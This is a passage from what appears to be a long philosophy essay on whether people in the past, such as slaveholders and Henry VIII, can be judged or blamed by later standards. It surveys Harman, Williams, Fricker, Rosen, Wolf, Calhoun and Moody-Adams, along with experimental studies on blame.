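Harman, an American philosopher, defended a narrower relativism that covers only one kind of moral judgement. We can say that a bus ought to be along in a minute, that a robber ought to have wiped off his fingerprints, or that a tsunami ought not to have happened, without morally criticising anybody. "She ought not to have betrayed him" is a moral criticism, and Harman calls judgements of this kind inner judgements. As Fricker explains, Harman's hypothesis is that they presuppose shared "motivational attitudes", so speakers can properly say what someone ought to have done only if that person shares enough of the motives that give the speakers their own moral reasons.

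Telling a man that he ought to have kept his promise implies that he had a reason to keep it. If keeping it would have served nothing he cared about, Harman thinks he had no such reason and that the criticism therefore does not apply to him.

Harman's example is Hitler, who he thinks was beyond the reach of the relevant moral considerations. On his view, people can say that the Holocaust ought not to have happened, but only in the sense that a tsunami ought not to have happened. Fricker finds this absurd, because Hitler is exactly the sort of person moral criticism is for. She writes that "a morality for which evil is beyond its remit is no morality at all". This is a little unfair to Harman, whose restriction covers only inner judgements and leaves people free to call Hitler evil. Still, he has to say that it is out of place to tell Hitler that he ought not to have murdered millions of people,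 a criticism most of us would consider the bare minimum.

Fricker suggests that Harman should instead require moral ideas to be shared at the level of the culture. Hitler grew up hearing the usual precepts against hatred and murder, so on this view he could be criticized for ignoring them, whatever his own motives had become.

Harman's view gives little support to the defence that someone was a man of his time. It depends on whether people share motives, and people living a thousand years apart may share them when neighbours do not. The encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)* also explains that a moral demand applies both to people who accept it and to people who reject it only out of ignorance. Suppose a slaveholder believed it was wrong to break up families but made an exception for enslaved families because he thought they would soon get over it. Harman could say that this man ought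 not to have sold a mother away from her children, but could not say the same of a slave trader who had never cared about anyone's family. Defenders of historical figures usually want the reverse, which is to protect the decent man who went along with his society.

Harman also held a broader view, that calling an act wrong is like calling a man tall. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without any comparison in mind. Likewise, an act is right or wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands. Harman describes the standard objection that, on this view, real disagreements would disappear. If a Quaker who says slavery is wrong means only that it is wrong by Quaker standards, a slaveholder can agree and go on holding slaves. But the Quakers plainly meant to contradict the slaveholders.

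### Bernard Williams and the relativism of distance

The English philosopher Bernard Williams had little patience with most kinds of relativism. Williams (1972), in *Interlude*, attacks a version that he calls vulgar relativism and describes as "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". It consists of three claims:

1. "Right" means "right for a given society".
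2. What is right for a given society is, roughly, what helps that society to function.
3. Therefore, it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim is inconsistent with the first, because it uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, and the first claim rules out that sense. According to *Interlude*, vulgar relativism was popular with liberal British administrators in West Africa, and Williams grants that it may have had good effects there. The administrators could say that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti and slide from that to the conclusion that nobody should stop it.

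Williams also thought that moral reactions go too deep for people to suspend them when they meet another society. The soldiers who went to Mexico with Cortez were not easily shocked, but the Aztecs' sacrificial temples horrified them. Williams thought it would be absurd to call this reaction parochial. It showed that they regarded the Aztecs as human beings, which their conduct did not always show. Someone might object that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico. Williams answers by asking whether a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody has to let it happen because he is trespassing.

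Thirteen years later, Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, looked for something in relativism that he could accept. He did not think ethics is objective in the way science is, but he denied that relativism follows. People who cannot prove their values to everyone may still apply them to everyone. He also denied that words like "right" contain a hidden reference to the speaker's society. People who have never thought about any other way of life could not have meant "right for us", and once they meet one, they have to decide what to think of it.

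Williams thinks that anyone who has learned how much moral outlooks vary, and why, needs a better response than that we are right and everyone else is wrong. He suggests that relativists and their opponents had both drawn a single line between "us" and everybody else, when other groups are at varying distances from us, and that the distance affects what we can sensibly say about them.

Williams measures the distance by asking whether anyone could take up the other outlook. An outlook is a "real option" for a group if they already live by it, or if they could adopt it in their actual circumstances while keeping their hold on reality and without extensive self-deception. Two outlooks are in real confrontation when both are real options for some group. They are in merely notional confrontation when people know about both but at least one is not a real option for them.

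The life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now. A group of enthusiasts could buy swords and swear oaths to a lord, but the society in which those oaths made sense no longer exists, and they would have to deceive themselves to believe that they were samurai. Williams says it would have been incoherent to try to live as a Teutonic Knight, a member of a medieval crusading order, in Nuremberg in the 1930s.

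Williams says that people can use the whole language of good and bad, right and wrong in real confrontations, but that in notional ones the relativist regards this language as inappropriate and makes no judgement. He calls this the relativism of distance. Unlike temporal moral relativism, it does not imply that the samurai acted rightly by his own standards or by any others. In a later essay, "Human Rights and Relativism", Williams asks whether he must really think of himself as judging every period of history, and imagines Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices.

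He stays silent because, as Fricker reads him, the main role of moral appraisal is to help people decide how to live and what to do about others. Nobody now has to decide whether to become a Bronze Age chief or what to do about one, so calling such a chief wicked would achieve very little.

Williams limits the idea to whole outlooks, so it does not apply to single practices. People can still call a distant individual brave or cruel, but this usually means taking him out of his society, and so not seeing him realistically. Criminals and dissenters are a special case, because their own contemporaries did not see them as living entirely by local values. The distance also has to be in time, because Williams says that all confrontations between living cultures in the modern world are real.

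Williams's largest exception is for justice. People can call a whole society just or unjust without asking whether anyone was to blame. Williams does not think that modern ideas of equal rights straightforwardly apply to the hierarchies of the past, but those societies had their own conceptions of justice, from which modern ones descend. Medieval Europeans knew that people elsewhere lived under other arrangements, but they did not know that another arrangement was possible for *them*, if indeed it was. Williams thinks their mistake was to believe that religion or the nature of things made their hierarchy necessary, and he wants people to ask whether the lower ranks accepted this belief only because of the power it was meant to justify. He is tentative about all this, and says only that justice *may* transcend the relativism of distance.

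### Fricker's objections to Williams

Miranda Fricker (2010) makes the fullest attack in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, though she shares Williams's dislike of moralising about the past. She first argues that his test rules out judging far too much of the past. Williams never said that people today cannot judge the Victorians, but his test implies that they should not. To live as the Victorians did, they would have to believe that women should not vote and feel real shame at showing an ankle. They could not do this sincerely, so the Victorian outlook is not a real option for them, and by Williams's test they should not appraise it. The same would be true of almost any past outlook.

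Fricker also argues that some living cultures fail the test. She doubts that a group of Western liberals could adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village rather than merely imitate it. If their confrontation with the village is only notional, Williams is wrong to say that all confrontations between living cultures are real, and he would have to give up judging some of his contemporaries.

This example is a weaker objection to Williams than it seems. He requires only that both outlooks be real options for *some* group, and they may well be for the villagers. The villagers already live by their own outlook, and he says explicitly that some version of modern life has become an option for members of traditional societies. He also says that the reverse is not true, but his condition does not require the liberals to be able to adopt the villagers' outlook. No living group has both a Bronze Age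 outlook and a modern one as real options, so Williams has a principled reason for treating living cultures differently from dead ones. But there are no living Victorians either, so this reply does not help him with the Victorians.

Fricker's most important objection is that the possibility of conversion has no clear bearing on whether people may judge. Williams's own comparison with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things give off, is awkward for him. No chemist today could sincerely adopt the theory, but everyone is willing to call it false. Williams accepts this, and would say that ethics is different because it is not objective. Fricker replies that a lack of objectivity does not require silence, since, as Williams had already conceded, people can apply values to the whole of history without thinking them objective.

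Williams's treatment of human sacrifice causes him similar trouble. He says that people who are horrified by another culture's sacrifices have not misunderstood them, because the ritual is still the deliberate killing of a captive, whatever it means to those who perform it. Fricker asks why the same description should not work across time. Williams thought it would be absurd to dismiss the horror that Cortez's soldiers felt at the Aztec temples. But because nobody can live by the Aztec outlook now, his view apparently makes it inappropriate for a reader today to condemn the same killings for the same reason, even though the only difference seems to be that everyone involved has died.

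Williams could answer that Cortez had to decide what to do and the reader does not. But people judge for other reasons too, and Fricker points out that one of them is to make sense of the past, which mattered a great deal to Williams. The 2020 essay *Can We Morally Judge the Past?* describes a similar criticism by George Crowder. People use the past for moral education, as Jewish communities did with the slogan "never again" after the Holocaust, and Crowder thinks that comparing the past with the present can also show where the present has got worse. He adds that the distant past is not completely alien, because Christians, Muslims and Buddhists still share values with people who died many centuries ago.

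Fricker calls the exception for justice ad hoc. If people may call an ancient society unjust because their idea of justice descends from older ones, they may also call it cruel, because their idea of cruelty descends from older ones too. Williams points out that people can discuss justice without blaming anybody, but they can discuss cruelty that way as well. Someone can call gladiatorial games cruel without deciding how far any particular Roman was at fault. Once cruelty is also an exception, the relativism of distance applies to little else. Fricker suspects that Williams was really bothered by the habit of blaming people in the remote past, and she defends a relativism about blame alone.

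She later became more sympathetic to him. In the lecture *A Humanistic Discipline*, Fricker (2020) argues that conversion plays almost no role in Williams's view and that what really limits judgement is whether conversation is possible. People work out their values partly by talking with others, including imagined others, and some past cultures are too remote to be partners even in an imagined discussion of how to live. This explains better than the original test why living cultures are always open to judgement, since people are already dealing with them. But it also reopens much of the past to judgement. Williams wrote a book, *Shame and Necessity*, about what modern people can learn from the ancient Greeks' ideas of shame and responsibility. If that counts as a conversation, it's unclear why modern people should not be allowed to disagree.

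### Gray's defence of Williams

Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, argues that Williams can answer Fricker. The defence depends on a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an "outlook", and mainly responds to Fricker's charge that his test gives the wrong results about which societies people may judge. Gray also stresses that this kind of relativist is a quietist where assessment is inappropriate. Such a relativist says nothing about the samurai, and so does not approve of him.

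Gray is right that much depends on what "outlook" means. If it includes everything a society felt strongly about, the Victorian outlook is certainly gone. But Williams says his relativism applies to "fairly large-scale systems" of beliefs and attitudes, which suggests something broader. In a broad enough sense, the Victorians may share an outlook with people today. They had elections and newspapers, and they argued about rights, including votes for women, which John Stuart Mill proposed in Parliament in 1867. People today who think Mill's opponents were wrong are taking a side in a Victorian argument without having to become Victorians.

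So Williams can probably answer the example of the Victorians by appealing to the meaning of "outlook", and his own definition of a real confrontation deals with the Yemeni village. But the appeal to "outlook" makes his view vague. Somebody has to say how much two societies must have in common before they share an outlook, and people who want to condemn a particular society will be tempted to require little.

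Gray's approach is much less promising as an answer to Fricker's question about conversion. A better account of outlooks may draw the line between societies that can be judged and those that cannot where Williams wanted it, but it cannot explain why people should stop judging there. That explanation has to come from Williams's claim about the purpose of moral appraisal, and Fricker and Crowder have given good reasons to think that appraisal is for more than deciding how to live. Quietism makes declining to judge less objectionable but gives no reason for doing so. The exception for justice also remains as ad hoc as before.

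Even if Gray's argument succeeded completely, it would do little to help people who defend Rodney or Churchill. Churchill died in 1965, and any test that allows people to judge the recent past allows them to judge him. Rodney's Delaware is more distant in time, but its people argued about liberty and rights in terms that Americans still use. If it were too remote to judge in other ways, people could still ask whether slavery there was unjust, because Williams left that question open for every society.

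## The case for condemning the act but excusing the person

Fricker objected that Williams stopped judging the remote past when he only needed to stop blaming the people in it. Most philosophers who think the period should count in a person's favour agree with her at least on this. They are blame relativists, who think the period affects how much a person is to blame but not how wrong the act was.

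Relativists about blame avoid the trouble that relativists about wrongness have with reformers. They can agree that the Germantown Quakers were right to condemn slavery in 1688, and then ask separately how far to blame their neighbours.

The view can excuse someone only if living in a society can keep people from recognizing a wrong, and if that kind of ignorance is an excuse. Philosophers who accept both claims disagree about why the ignorance is an excuse, so they excuse different people.

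### Greek slavery and the dictator's son

In a 1982 paper, "Is Virtue Possible?", the American philosopher Michael Slote argued that the ancient Greeks were unable to see that slavery was wrong. He attributed this to social and historical forces rather than to the stupidity or selfishness of individual Greeks. Philosophers now use the name "inability thesis" for the general claim that a culture can make its members unable to see that some practice is wrong. If Slote was right, an Athenian who kept slaves could not have seen that it was wrong, however hard he tried to be good.

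Susan Wolf's 1987 example of JoJo is the standard illustration of how upbringing could have this effect. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him, and as an adult also sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he wholeheartedly says yes.

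Wolf used the example of JoJo to argue against a theory of responsibility that she traced to Harry Frankfurt and others. On that theory, people are responsible for an act when it comes from their deepest self, meaning the desires or values they stand by on reflection. JoJo easily passes this test, but Wolf doubted that he was responsible, because hardly anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She added that the deepest self must also be sane, meaning that the person can tell right from wrong. She adapted this condition from the legal test for insanity.

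She then applied the condition to slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists. She thought that they were not fully responsible either, because misguided societies had given them mistaken values that they could not help having. This is closer to an exemption than to an ordinary excuse, because on her view the person lacks some moral capacity. But the insanity is only partial, since a slaveholder who was blind about slavery could still see clearly that it is wrong to cheat a neighbour. His admirers could therefore still praise him for other things.

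JoJo's case is quite different from a typical slaveholder's, because JoJo had an extremely odd childhood and most slaveholders had a normal one for their time and class. Inferring inability from ignorance is also shaky. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, point out that JoJo's failure to know that torture is wrong does not show that he *could not* have known it. Similarly, the failure of Slote's Greeks to condemn slavery is some evidence that they were unable to, but they may have had the ability and not used it.

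### Experiments on blaming JoJo

Wolf assumed that most readers would agree with her about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker had noticed that their students agreed only after a lot of coaching, so they ran an experiment. Ninety students at Bowling Green State University each read one of three stories, thirty per story, and rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

The first story left out JoJo's upbringing, and the average rating was 5.8. The second was close to Wolf's original, but with the country entirely cut off from the outside world. The average fell to 4.77, but no student thought that JoJo was free of blame. In the third story, JoJo spends a year abroad at the age of 21, learns that other leaders treat their subjects with respect, and goes home to torture people anyway. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected this to make him look worse. The average was 4.93, and the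 difference from 4.77 could have been due to chance, although they suspected that a larger sample might have shown a difference.

A second experiment, reported in *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2014), used a more ordinary wrongdoer. Tom, a white racist, spits on a black man who has tripped and fallen. One group of 84 people read that Tom's teachers in New Orleans had taught him to respect everyone equally and that he chose racism as an adult. This group rated his blame at 6.68 out of 7 on average. Another 84 people read that Tom grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where people taught him that he had a duty to humiliate non-white people. This second group's average rating was 5.4.

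Other participants read versions in which Tom goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. They rated how much praise he deserved, and the Tom from the island scored higher, at 5.40 against 4.28. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that because it is harder for the Tom from the island to see what he ought to do, people think he deserves less blame for missing it and more credit for getting it right. They modelled the Tom who helps on Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape even though he thinks he will go to hell for it.

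Two later studies complicate this explanation. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, repeated the result about blame with 307 people online. They also found that participants thought spitting on the man reflected less of who Tom really was if he had grown up on the island. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton (2021), in *Blame Mitigation*, told their 413 participants that Tom was a racist deep down. They concluded that people blame a badly brought-up man less partly because they think he was less able to know that he was doing wrong, which is the blame relativist's reason, but also because they think the act reflects his deep self less.

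The experiments count against Wolf's claim that people do not hold JoJo responsible, though they support a partial excuse. They bear less directly on people in the past, because Tom and JoJo had unusual childhoods and no participant rated someone whose whole society agreed with him. JoJo's year abroad is the hardest result for a blame relativist to explain. If his excuse was that he had never come across a better way of ruling, a year among better rulers should have removed most of it. Perhaps the students thought a year was not enough to undo twenty years with his father. If so, they were excusing him for how hard it was to change his mind, and a slaveholder who had read the arguments against slavery could claim some of the same excuse.

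### Rosen's regress

Gideon Rosen's argument for excusing people starts from much more ordinary cases. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) describes a man called Ed who wanders onto private land without knowing it. He is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed a row of clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and there were none. He could have checked the property records at the municipal office, but nobody expects that of a man going for a walk. Rosen adds that even if someone had slipped a detailed map into Ed's backpack, so that he could have found out very easily, he would still not be to blame, because he had no reason to look. Whether Ed is to blame depends on what he had a duty to find out, which is much less than what he could have found out.

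Rosen thinks that moral ignorance works in the same way. With some help from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out the argument in its general form, it runs like this:

1. A person who does wrong without knowing that it is wrong is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs directly. So he is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from something he did or failed to do earlier, such as refusing to listen to an objection, and only if he is to blame for that.
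3. Either he knew at the time that the earlier act was wrong, or he did not. If he did not, the first two steps apply to the earlier act as well, and the search moves further back.
4. The search has to stop somewhere. So if he is to blame at all, at some point he did something that he knew to be wrong.

Philosophers use the term akrasia for acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. Someone who refuses to read a pamphlet against slavery, knowing that he ought to read it, acts akratically. If he stays ignorant as a result, he is to blame for his ignorance and for what he does because of it.

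Rosen's best-known case, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), is an ancient Hittite lord who owns slaves. He buys and sells people who have fallen into debt or been defeated in battle, makes them work without pay, and separates families when it suits him. He knows that being a slave is dreadful, just as being ill is dreadful. But nobody he knows has ever objected to slavery on principle, and it has not occurred to him that it might be wrong.

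The first step implies that the lord is to blame for owning slaves only if he is to blame for not knowing that it is wrong. The second implies that he is to blame for not knowing only if he failed in some earlier duty to think or enquire. Rosen finds no such failure. The lord may have been as thoughtful and conscientious as anyone could ask, and it would still have taken a moral genius to recognise that a practice everybody accepted was wrong. Rosen concludes that people today should condemn what the lord did and feel rueful about the world that produced him, but should not be angry with him. He adds that the average lord "is not Thomas Jefferson", who knew the case against slavery. Rosen's example therefore does little to excuse Rodney. It also assumes that nobody in the ancient Near East objected to slavery, though most of the people most likely to object left no writing.

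The argument is just as uncomfortable in recent cases. Rosen describes Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. If asked why, he would have said "because they're girls" and thought that was reason enough. Rosen thinks that Smith treated his daughters unfairly but is probably not to blame. When they reproach him years later, it would be unseemly for him to do anything but apologise. Yet on Rosen's view he has a good defence, and his daughters ought to forgive him. It seems a lot to ask them to give up their resentment because their father's prejudice was common.

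Rosen then extends the excuse to people who know the moral rules but do not care about them. In his example, a woman called Bonnie elbows a parent with two small children into the gutter and takes their taxi. She knows she had no right to it, but she thinks other people's rights matter very little. Rosen says this is ignorance too, because she is mistaken about how much those rights matter. A virus has altered her brain and made her selfish. Rosen excuses her because she is not to blame for catching it, and has since thought hard about the arguments for caring about others and honestly found them unconvincing. He suspects that the usual causes of bad character resemble the virus in every way that matters, since people do not choose them either.

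If this argument is right, people are to blame only if their wrongdoing goes back to a moment of akrasia, when they knowingly acted against their own judgement. Such moments are very hard to identify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen argued in 2004 that a person who knowingly acts against his judgement looks just like one who has talked himself out of that judgement at the last minute. He concluded that nobody can be confident that any particular person is to blame for anything. The encyclopedia applies the principle to the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. If they did not know that this was wrong, they are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing, which on the full argument requires that they knowingly did wrong at some earlier moment.

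Many people will take this as a sign that one of the steps is false. Elizabeth Harman rejects the first in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She holds that people can be to blame for wrongs they sincerely thought permissible, even if they formed their beliefs responsibly. Common reactions also suggest that moral ignorance excuses less than factual ignorance. Mason (2015) describes someone who pulls a lever with no way of knowing that it will kill puppies. He is clearly not to blame, but most of us are less ready to excuse a person who knew what the lever did and didn't know that killing puppies was bad.

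Another response is to accept that blame requires knowledge, but not the conscious awareness of wrongdoing that Rosen's argument requires. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji imagines a woman named Tara who believes it is wrong to get drunk but isn't thinking of this as she drinks a third gin and tonic. Haji thinks she may still be to blame. Like Tara, a slaveholder who believed it was cruel to take a child from its mother may not have been thinking of this when he signed a bill of sale. Neil Levy, who defends a regress like Rosen's, replies that people cannot reason from a thought they are not having. But requiring conscious awareness seems too strict. A father who forgets to fetch his daughter from school isn't thinking that he ought to fetch her, yet she has good reason to blame him.

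The regress is also a strange argument for defending Churchill, because it has very little to do with the past. It excuses Bonnie and the Hittite lord equally, and it would even excuse Churchill's critics, since most of them sincerely believe they are right to blame him.

### Fricker's schoolmaster

Fricker wants an excuse that covers the Hittite lord but not Bonnie. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*, she agrees with Rosen that people are not to blame for acting on moral ignorance that is not their fault, but she disagrees about when it is their fault. Rosen thinks people are not at fault for their ignorance if they have thought the matter over honestly and carefully. He argues that even if President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, he is not to blame if he weighed the arguments on both sides as scrupulously as such a decision requires. Fricker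 says that a man who had the moral ideas he needed, did his best with them and reached a terrible conclusion is still to blame for what he did.

She argues that moral ignorance excuses a person only when it is structural, that is, when it comes from his place in history or culture. He could not be expected to act on a moral idea that the people of his time had not yet formed. Personal ignorance, which comes from someone's own obtuseness or experiences, does not excuse him, though it may make him less to blame. To tell the two apart, she asks what moral thinking was routine at the time. She does not judge everyone by the exceptional insights that a few people in any period may have, even if those insights later become common.

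Fricker's main example is a schoolmaster who regularly canes boys. He does not enjoy it or deceive himself about it. He lives at a time when nearly everyone regards caning as a proper part of school discipline, and he sincerely believes it is right, perhaps even good for the boys. Fricker says that his acts are bad, because he is assaulting children, but that nobody should blame him, since he is thinking as people of his time routinely do.

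A second schoolmaster in the same period has come to see that caning is brutal, but he keeps doing it. Fricker holds him to the standard he has reached himself, so he is blameworthy even though his less perceptive colleagues are not. He may deserve very little blame, because the school expects him to cane, he could lose his job if he refuses, and nobody has taught him another way to keep order. Fricker accepts the odd result that seeing further than his colleagues leaves him worse off than they are. This is less unfair than it sounds, because he can avoid the blame by no longer caning, while his colleagues do not know they have any reason to stop.

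The distinction between structural and personal ignorance is harder to defend. Fricker says that a brutish teacher today is to blame even if he cannot see what is wrong with beating children. She says the same of a man whose own teachers beat him until he came to regard it as normal. This man did no more to choose his ignorance than the earlier schoolmaster did. Fricker excuses the schoolmaster on the grounds that people should not blame someone for failing to do what they could not reasonably expect of him, and that seems to apply equally to this man. She calls it moral luck that only one of them is excused, but that does not make the difference fair.

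*What's the Point of Blame?* (Fricker 2014) contains material for a better answer. Fricker says that nobody is to blame for failing to be a moral hero, and that a person must be able to draw on the moral ideas that his culture and period supply. The first schoolmaster would have had to work out an idea that his society did not yet have, which would have been heroic. The man whose teachers beat him only has to take in something that everyone around him already knows. That may be very hard for him, and his childhood is a good reason to blame him less, but it is not heroism. On this reading, JoJo is probably to blame too. His father's values were hardly the routine thinking of the country, since the father's victims presumably knew that it is wrong to torture people on a whim. The Ohio students thought roughly the same, blaming JoJo a good deal but less than a dictator with no such childhood.

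Fricker's view also lets her blame people who lived centuries ago. Henry VIII had his second wife, Anne Boleyn, put to death in 1536. The Tudors took it for granted that a king needed a male heir, and Fricker thinks readers have to understand this to understand Henry. But she still blames him, because plenty of people in his day could see, without exceptional insight, that there was something wrong with killing a wife who had proved a disappointment. For Fricker, blame depends on how easily a person could have reached the moral idea, and Henry could have seen that killing his wife was wrong much more easily than the Hittite lord could have seen that slavery was.

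Her test requires someone to decide whose thinking counts as routine, which is nearly the same problem that temporal relativists had with dominant standards. Fricker considers a teenager who grows up on an estate with a powerful gang culture. If the gang is his culture, some of his moral ignorance is structural and he has an excuse. If his culture is the country around the estate, he probably does not. She says this is a moral question without a settled answer. The same uncertainty affects Rodney, since what was routine among Delaware landowners was not routine among Quakers or among the people he enslaved. But this is a smaller problem for Fricker than for a relativist, because a mistake about whose thinking was routine may lead her to excuse the wrong person but not to call the act acceptable.

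### Disappointment, reproach and the number of dissenters

Fricker's third schoolmaster teaches a few years later. More people now say that caning is cruel, but theirs is not yet the usual view, and he complacently goes on as before. Fricker still does not blame him, because the routine thinking of the time still accepted caning. But she thinks people may feel what she calls moral-epistemic disappointment in him. This is a criticism of him personally for a failure of moral imagination when a better way of thinking was coming within his reach. He might feel it about himself after he retires. It would be more than the regret of a driver who has hit a child through no fault of his own, but less than self-blame.

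This idea is useful because many people in the past seem to deserve something between blame and a full excuse. But it shows that Fricker has stated her principle too narrowly. She says that blame is inappropriate when a person's position in history made him *unable* to have the necessary thought. The third schoolmaster was able to have it, or there would be no reason to be disappointed in him. His protection from blame must come from having done about as well as most people of his time, and it is much less obvious that this should protect anyone. The point about moral heroes helps only if agreeing with a growing minority takes heroism.

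In her 1989 paper "Responsibility and Reproach", the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun considered periods when a small group has worked out that a common practice is wrong but its reasons have not yet reached everyone else. Her main example was everyday sexism. She granted that many of these men were not blameworthy, since their whole society had told them that their behaviour was normal, but she argued that women could still be justified in reproaching them. If critics excuse everyone who does not know better, they seem to permit the practice, and those people never learn that it is wrong.

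Calhoun therefore separates whether a man deserves blame from whether it is right to reproach him, two questions that people usually treat as one. Fricker judges him more mildly, whereas Calhoun keeps the ordinary language of reproach and gives a different reason for using it. In advising Smith's daughters, Fricker would ask how widely people in 1952 already thought that girls should go to college, and might allow the daughters to be disappointed in him. Calhoun could tell them to reproach him, because that is how he will come to understand what he did. The weakness of Calhoun's proposal is that Smith will naturally take a reproach to mean that he is to blame. If his daughters do not think he is, they are saying something they do not quite believe for the sake of its effect.

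Half of Calhoun's reason does not apply to the dead, because nobody can teach Rodney anything. The other half may still apply, since a museum panel that excuses him too readily could leave visitors thinking that slavery was not so bad. But that is a reason to be clear that slavery was wrong, and it would be unjust to exaggerate one man's guilt to educate visitors.

In Fricker's account, both blame and disappointment depend on how available a moral idea was to the person at the time. She asks whether one schoolboy, or five, or ten, telling the master that he has no right to beat them would be enough to make the idea available to him. She doubts that there is any rule, and says that philosophers have to leave this question to historians.

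The history of caning in Britain shows how hard Fricker's test can be to apply. Teachers founded a society to oppose physical punishment in schools in 1968, and the House of Commons voted to abolish it in state schools in 1986, by a majority of one. A master who caned boys in 1950 probably fits Fricker's first description. By 1980, he would have had colleagues campaigning against it. If the votes of MPs are any guide, the country was almost evenly divided by 1986 and neither opinion was routine, so the test gives no clear answer for a year like that.

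Counting dissenters would not help much, because it also matters who they are and whether anyone listens to them. A schoolmaster can dismiss ten boys who object to the cane on the grounds that boys do not want to be hit, but they know better than he does what it is like. If their objections do not count because he never took boys seriously, his own contempt helps to excuse him. Rodney's letters raise the same difficulty. The pleas that his brother passed on from the farms were a moral objection, and Rodney dismissed them. The people there were objecting to a sale and not to slavery in general, but nobody needed a theory of slavery to understand them.

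### Fricker's later account of blame

In *Minimalist Blame*, a 2025 draft lecture, Fricker now defines blame as finding fault with someone from an accusatory stance, which need not involve anger or resentment. In her 2014 paper, she had assumed that a person who tells a wrongdoer he is at fault needs some emotion to get his attention. She now thinks the accusation is enough, and that a judge or juror can blame a defendant without feeling anything much.

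Fricker does not discuss people in the past in this lecture, but her definition affects what she had said about them earlier. It removes the defence that only a self-righteous person could be angry with someone who died centuries ago, because a historian can blame Henry VIII calmly.

It also makes the third schoolmaster's position less secure. Fricker now lists disappointment among the emotional forms that blame can take, whereas in her earlier paper it was what remained when blame was out of place. By the new definition, a critic who accuses the schoolmaster of complacency in a disappointed tone is blaming him. To express disappointment without blame, she must find fault without accusing him, which Fricker thinks is possible. A cooking teacher can tell a pupil that she uses too much salt, and a person can tell a close friend that he behaved cruelly while fully accepting his excuse. But this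 takes some care, because a remark like "he really should have seen it by then" sounds like an accusation in any tone of voice.

The larger change concerns the purpose of blaming the dead. Fricker still thinks that blame is worthwhile because it brings people to share an understanding of what one of them has done. Her model is the scene in Jane Austen's *Emma* where Mr Knightley tells Emma that she has been cruel to Miss Bates. Emma argues with him at first and then feels remorse. Fricker says blame may be "largely a waste of energy" when the person accused never learns of it, and Henry VIII never will. Her earlier paper defended blaming him as part of making sense of the past. She could still say so, but on the new account this is far from blame's main purpose.

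Fricker also argues in the lecture that we can judge someone blameworthy without blaming him. In her example, a passenger on a crowded bus looks up from her book, notices that someone has failed to give up his seat to a person who obviously needs it, and goes back to reading. A historian could likewise record that Henry was at fault and had no excuse, without blaming him. If that is enough, much of the dispute about blaming the dead is about whether they were blameworthy, which still depends on what they were in a position to know.

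## The case against excusing people for the beliefs of their age

Wolf, Rosen and Fricker all think people can be blameless for failing to see that a common practice is wrong. Michele Moody-Adams, an American philosopher, attacked this idea in a 1994 paper, "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance", and again in her 1997 book *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*. Other philosophers have since attacked it on different grounds, so a defence of Rodney that answers Moody-Adams may not answer their objections.

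### Moody-Adams and affected ignorance

Affected ignorance is ignorance that a person maintains by choosing not to find out what he could. Mason and Wilson (2017), in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, give an example that resembles one of Moody-Adams's. A tabloid editor orders her reporters to find out whom a celebrity is sleeping with, then avoids any conversation about their methods. She can truthfully say in court that she has no idea how to hack a phone. But she must have suspected that her reporters were doing it, and hardly anyone would excuse her.

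Moody-Adams thinks people are often in a similar position towards the customs of their own society. Free Greeks lived more comfortably because of slavery, which gave them a strong motive not to examine it. Slote put their failure to condemn slavery down to inability, but we would expect the same failure if they had preferred not to examine it.

Moody-Adams also thinks that people who blame a culture misunderstand what a culture is. A culture does nothing by itself. It survives because people keep following its customs, which takes judgement, since no custom settles in advance how to apply it when circumstances change. A society that wrecked its members' judgement would not last long. She blames people who use their judgement to carry on a cruel custom. She adds that everyone who has learned a language can imagine a different society, because anyone who can say that there are slaves can also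 say that there are none.

Moody-Adams suspects that the inability thesis appeals to people partly because it comforts them, letting them think well of their ancestors and overlook how easily ordinary, decent people do terrible things. Mason (2015) develops this point in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*. We feel that slaveholders were much like us and that we would have owned slaves in their place, so we conclude that they were not to blame. But if we would have whipped people and sold their children, we would have been bad people, and it is only by luck that we are not.

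Moody-Adams has a good reply to anyone who infers from people's ignorance that they could not have known better, but ignorance is equally weak evidence that they refused to know. A motive for avoiding a question does not show that someone avoided it. In *Knowing Better*, Freedman gets round this problem by arguing that people often have motivated ignorance, which suits their interests, without having wilfully chosen it. They can still be to blame for it if the facts were easy to know, because they benefit from it at other people's expense. On this view, a slaveholder can be to blame even if nobody can show that he chose to look away, but whether he is depends heavily on how easy it was for him to know.

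### Benson's reply

In *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), Benson defends a modest form of the inability thesis. He thinks some cultural influences free some people from responsibility for some of their wrongs, and a few good cases are enough to show this. He agrees with Moody-Adams that philosophers have often excused people too freely.

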